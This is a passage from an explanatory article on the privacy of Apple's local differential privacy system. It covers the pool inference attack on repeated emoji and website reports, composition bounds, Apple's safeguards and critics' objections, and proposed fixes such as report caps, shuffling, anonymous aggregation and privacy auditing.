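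Researchers have long known that the plain sum is pessimistic. It assumes that every report leaks as much as it possibly can, always in the same direction. In practice, some reports point toward the truth and others away from it. Advanced composition takes this into account, in exchange for a small probability p that the guarantee fails. For n reports, *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) gives the bound as

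ε_total = ε · √(2n · ln(1/p)) + n · ε · (e^ε − 1)

For 180 reports at ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of one in a million, the total privacy loss is about 9 instead of 18. A sharper formula in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) lowers it to about 8. That still allows the odds to shift by a factor of nearly 3,000 in a case where the attack revealed nothing.

Advanced composition, a sharper formula for the total, does not correct the ranking either. It lowers the total for 180 reports at ε = 1 from 180 to about 154, but does not improve on the plain sum of 28 for seven reports at ε = 4. The attacker scored the same in both cases, yet the formal totals still differ by a factor of more than five.

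### What follows for the guarantee

The attack doesn't break the formal guarantee, and the sum of the ε values across reports is still a valid upper bound on the privacy loss. A small total protects against every attack, whatever pools the attacker chooses and whatever they already know. A large total doesn't give that assurance, but it doesn't show that anyone can exploit the data either, so the practical risk has to be measured in tests with realistic attackers. Tang and colleagues mention a proposal by Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan for an "Epsilon Registry" of differential privacy deployments. These results suggest that such a registry would need to list the ε of each report and the number of reports separately, because many reports with a small ε can have the same total as a few with a large ε.

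The result at ε = 0.1 doesn't prove that 180 reports are safe against other attacks. The news readers in the test varied their choices, which made them harder to tell apart. If a person's reports instead always concern the same website, and the attacker wants to know which of two sites it is, then under the theorem 180 reports at ε = 0.1 can multiply the odds for the correct site by up to about 3.4 on average. After two years of daily reports, that limit rises to about 140.

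## Apple's safeguards, the objections and the possible fixes

The attack needs many reports from the same person, and Apple says its system prevents anyone from linking them. According to Apple's web article on the system, the reports contain no device identifier and no record of when the user typed the emoji or visited the site. The server that receives them discards the IP address and the time of arrival, then separates emoji reports from website reports and shuffles each group before counting. If Apple does all this, an attacker who obtains the stored data cannot tell which of the noisy reports came from the same person.

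Gadotti and colleagues agree that these steps would limit an attacker to one report per person, but they object that users have to trust Apple to carry them out.

Apple defended itself in much the same way in 2017, after Tang and colleagues criticized its privacy settings. AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says* reports that the company disputed how far it could connect data with a particular person. It pointed to its limits on storage time, its rejection of IP addresses and its opt-in requirement. It also complained that the researchers had added up the ε values for all types of data, as if someone could piece them together. That is a fair reply to a daily total covering four types of data, but it doesn't answer the pool inference attack, which needs only one type.

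Apple does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2022 paper, and Brogan's article for Imperial includes no comment from the company.

### What outsiders can check

The device adds the noise, so outsiders can inspect the code that does it, as Tang and colleagues did. Users can also open the reports and look for an identifier. But nobody outside Apple can see what the server does with IP addresses. Apple writes in its article that the server discards "any association between multiple records", which implies that some association exists when the records arrive.

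Building a six-month history of one person would still take deliberate effort. IP addresses change, and households share them, so a history built from logged addresses would miss some of the person's reports and include other people's. An identifier inside each report would work much better, but researchers might notice it.

Tang and colleagues also warned that Apple could weaken the protection without anyone knowing. The version of macOS they studied had a maximum ε of 2 written into its code. If a configuration file set a higher value, the software used 1 instead and effectively kept the record out of the reports. The values of 4 and 8 that Apple published three months later are above that maximum, so Apple must have raised or removed it. Twice in six months, the privacy allowance on the researchers' test machine also jumped for no reason they could find. They thought Apple's server might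 have triggered the change remotely.

Tang and colleagues accepted that Apple sends no identifiers and suggested that researchers study how much this reduces the harm from an ever-growing privacy loss.

### Is the noise needed at all?

Gadotti told Brogan that Apple's measures "fully rely on trusting that Apple will enforce them", which defeats the purpose of a technical safeguard. De Montjoye said that learning the skin tone someone picks for emojis or the political leaning of the news sites they visit would be "a concrete privacy violation."

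The trust argument calls into question whether the noise is useful, as Gadotti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If Apple reliably removes identifiers, the noise is mostly unnecessary, because a collection of true emojis without names would already be private in most settings. If Apple keeps identifiers, the noise protects people with strong habits for only weeks or months.

The noise helps in a few situations. Some data can identify a person even with no identifier attached. Apple also collects new words that people type, and a new word might be a rare surname or a password. The noise hides such a word unless many people type it. Emojis from a fixed list of 2,600 carry little risk of this kind. Noise also helps if a hacker intercepts one day's reports before the server has removed the IP addresses. The hacker would get only one noisy emoji report per person, which reveals very little.

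The noise would also slow the attack if Apple started keeping identifiers, whether by choice or under a court order. Apple could not restore links it had already discarded, so any history would start from that day. In the emoji simulation, even the strong attacker was right about only 29% of users after a week. The delay would be much shorter for news sites at ε = 8, where a week of reports was often enough for the attack to succeed.

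Paul Francis of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems defended Apple on different grounds. In *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, he argues that Apple's ε values can't show whether a government that subpoenaed the data could identify specific people, because ε is only a worst-case bound and the data may be much safer than it implies. His own group had collected statistics from more than 13,000 volunteers at ε = 1, and concluded that it could have gathered far more from each of them without coming near to identifying anyone.

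Francis is right about the bound, but identifying people is a different problem from pool inference, where the attacker already knows whose reports they hold and wants to learn one of that person's habits. His experience is therefore weak evidence about this attack.

In 2017, Access Now thought that even malicious Apple employees would find it nearly impossible to learn much about one user, because Apple removes identifying information from the reports and analyzes them only in aggregate. But it objected to Apple's marketing because differential privacy is a strict mathematical standard and Apple's system fell short of it over time.

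### Overstated promises

Both sides have overstated the guarantees of local differential privacy. The attack doesn't formally violate Apple's guarantee, which covers only each individual event, but Brogan reports the Imperial researchers as saying that it "violates the guarantees" the method is supposed to offer.

De Montjoye's statement that a collector can "never" learn anything sensitive under a strict implementation is also too strong. Whenever ε is above zero, a user's answer can still shift the collector's odds of guessing the truth. Even at ε = 1, which is within the researchers' rule of thumb, a randomized-response answer is true 73% of the time.

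Apple says in its overview that differential privacy transforms the data on the device so that Apple "can never associate the data it receives to any individual user", but noise cannot ensure this. If a noisy report arrives with an IP address, Apple can still connect it to a household until its server deletes the address.

### A lower ε or fewer reports

The simplest fix is to add more noise. Gadotti and colleagues simulated how accurately a curator could estimate item popularity at different values of ε. The table gives the average percentage error, excluding the least popular fifth of the items.

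| ε | 1 million reports | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,659% | 563% | 175% | 58% |
| 4 | 376% | 119% | 40% | 19% |
| 8 | 126% | 40% | 19% | 14% |

With 100 million reports, lowering ε from 8 to 1 raises the error from 19% to 175%. Gadotti and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy would probably be unacceptable.

How much the noise matters depends on what Apple wants to count. It adds about the same absolute error to every item, so it can obscure the counts of rare items but barely affects those of popular ones. By Apple's error formula, 100 million reports at ε = 1 give a typical error of about 20,000 per count. For an emoji that makes up 1% of use, with a count of a million, that is an error of only 2%. But Apple estimates emoji use separately for each keyboard language, and in a language with a million reports the error for the same emoji would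 be about 20%.

Website popularity is harder to measure. With 100 million reports spread over 250,000 domains, the average domain has a count of 400, but the typical error is about 1,400 even at ε = 8. Apple can therefore measure only the more popular sites. At ε = 1, a site would need about 14 times as many reports as at ε = 8 to stand out as clearly from the error.

Apple could instead cap the number of reports per person. In the news test, the attacker scored the same with seven reports at ε = 4 as with 180 at ε = 1. For the curator, the typical error relative to each count would be only about 9% larger with the seven reports, by Apple's formula. But the total privacy loss would be at most 28 instead of 180, so the cap gives a much better formal guarantee for a similar loss of accuracy. (A total of 28 is still far too high to rule out other attacks.)

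Gadotti and colleagues point out that a cap might make it impossible to learn how preferences change. A phone that sent its seven reports in the first week could never report an emoji that became popular later. Spreading the reports out would help. If 100 million devices each sent one report every 100 days, Apple would still receive a million reports a day, and each device's seven reports would last almost two years. Small language groups would suffer most because they have few devices.

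### Reusing stored noise

Apple's devices draw new noise for every report, which lets an attacker average it out. Google's RAPPOR avoids this by storing a noisy version of each value and basing all later reports of that value on it. An attacker can then recover only the stored noisy version, no matter how many reports they collect about that value. Arcolezi and Gambs note that Microsoft used a similar method in Windows 10.

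Storing the noise for each emoji and reusing it would weaken pool inference but might not stop it. Someone who typed the medium-light thumbs-up every day would give the attacker one independent piece of evidence instead of hundreds, but someone who used 30 different medium-light emojis would still give 30. Gadotti and colleagues suggest adapting their attack to measure how much protection remains.

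Stored noise also creates new risks. A noisy row of 1,024 bits is almost certainly unique, so a phone that sent the same row twice would let the curator link the two reports without any identifier. RAPPOR reduces this risk by adding a second round of fresh noise each time it reports. Attackers may also be able to notice when a person's value changes. Arcolezi and Gambs give the example of someone who starts a diet while an app monitors their calories.

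Another weakness arises when related values have separate privacy budgets. Access Now found that Chrome on Android reported a website's address once when the site displayed an app banner and again when the user dismissed it. The two reports drew on separate budgets, although both revealed a visit to the same site. Apple handles this better, because all emoji reports draw on one budget, but it renews that budget every day.

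### Shuffling and anonymous aggregation

Shuffling removes the cause of the problem by making one person's reports impossible to link to each other. An intermediary collects the noisy reports, mixes them and passes them to the curator.

Having an intermediary mix the reports also strengthens the protection of each one, so a guarantee that is weak for a single report becomes much stronger in a large crowd. Suppose a million people answer a yes-or-no question by randomized response at ε = 4. About 18,000 of them lie, and the number of "yes" answers varies by about 133 by chance. After mixing, the curator can learn only the total, which one person's answer changes by at most one.

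According to Apple's article, its server already shuffles the reports, but this makes Apple its own intermediary. An outside intermediary would be better, although Gadotti and colleagues warn that it could collude with the curator to link the reports again. A mix network, which passes data through several independent parties, would be safer but is extremely hard to deploy. Apple and Google have used shuffled differential privacy in their COVID-19 exposure notification system.

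Apple's researchers have since proposed a more ambitious design in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023). The design splits each contribution between two servers so that neither can read it alone.

1. The operator publishes a "recipe" that states what the system will count, how devices add noise, how likely each device is to take part, and how many contributions the servers must combine before releasing a result.
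2. Each device decides at random whether to take part. If it does, it adds noise to its data and splits every number into two shares. To send a 1, for example, it might send 700 to one server and −699 to the other. (The real system uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that each share looks completely random.)
3. The device encrypts the shares and sends them through relays that hide where they came from. An anonymous token proves that the device is genuine and has not already contributed.
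4. Each server adds up its own shares. Once there are enough contributions, the servers combine their two sums to get the total.

The random choice of devices adds protection as long as nobody can tell which ones took part. If a procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy and each device joins with probability q, the new value is

ε′ = ln(1 + q · (e^ε − 1))

At ε = 4 and a 1% chance of taking part, ε′ is about 0.43.

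An attacker who controlled one of the servers would see only random shares and totals, not the individual reports that pool inference needs. If an attacker controlled both, users would have only the protection of shuffling and sampling, which Talwar and colleagues consider reasonably strong for ordinary statistics.

This design comes much closer to meeting Gadotti's objection than Apple's 2017 system. Talwar and colleagues explicitly want to replace a curator's promises about its behavior with technical enforcement. Users would still have to trust that the two servers don't collude and that Apple's device software follows the recipe, but outsiders can inspect that software and the published recipes. Talwar and colleagues present the system as a proposal, so it doesn't show how Apple handles emoji or website reports today.

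### Apple's newer systems

Apple now also uses differential privacy to improve its AI features. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes two systems, both limited to people who share device analytics.

The first concerns Genmoji, which generates emoji-like pictures from a written description. To learn which descriptions are popular, Apple polls randomly chosen devices about whether they have seen a particular fragment of text, and each device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple says it sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. It planned to extend the method to other features, including Image Playground and Writing Tools.

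The second system helps Apple write realistic artificial emails for training and testing its models. Apple generates many artificial messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features like its topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of its owner's recent emails and reports the closest match under differential privacy. Apple learns which artificial messages are most often the closest match, and the real emails never leave the device.

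The noise and the local processing of emails are technical protections, which outsiders could in principle check on the device. Apple says the answers include no IP address or ID that it could link to an Apple Account. It doesn't explain whether relays hide the IP address from Apple or Apple's server deletes it, so for now this is an organizational promise.

Apple's account gives no ε for either system and doesn't say how often Apple may poll the same device, though both affect how well pool inference works. An attacker who could link many of one person's email answers might group the artificial messages by topic, such as illness or debt, and look for a group that the person's answers favor. Polling only a few devices at a time should make this harder, because each person would then send few answers.

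Researchers have better tools for checking such systems than they did in 2017. Arcolezi and Gambs built an auditing program that attacks a mechanism many times and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attacker's success. They used it to find a bug in a published software package, where the measured privacy loss exceeded the stated ε. They also extended the audit to repeated reports of the same value, partly to learn about systems like Apple's that don't store their noise.

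With a million trials, the auditing program cannot measure an ε above about 12, even if the attacker never makes a mistake, so it could not confirm the total of 720 that Apple's emoji settings allow after 180 days. The measured ε also depends on the attack. When Arcolezi and Gambs hashed each item to a single bit and added no noise, the measured ε for one report was below 1, although the formal value was infinite. An audit of Apple's newer systems would therefore need the settings that Apple has not published, as well as attacks on many linked answers.
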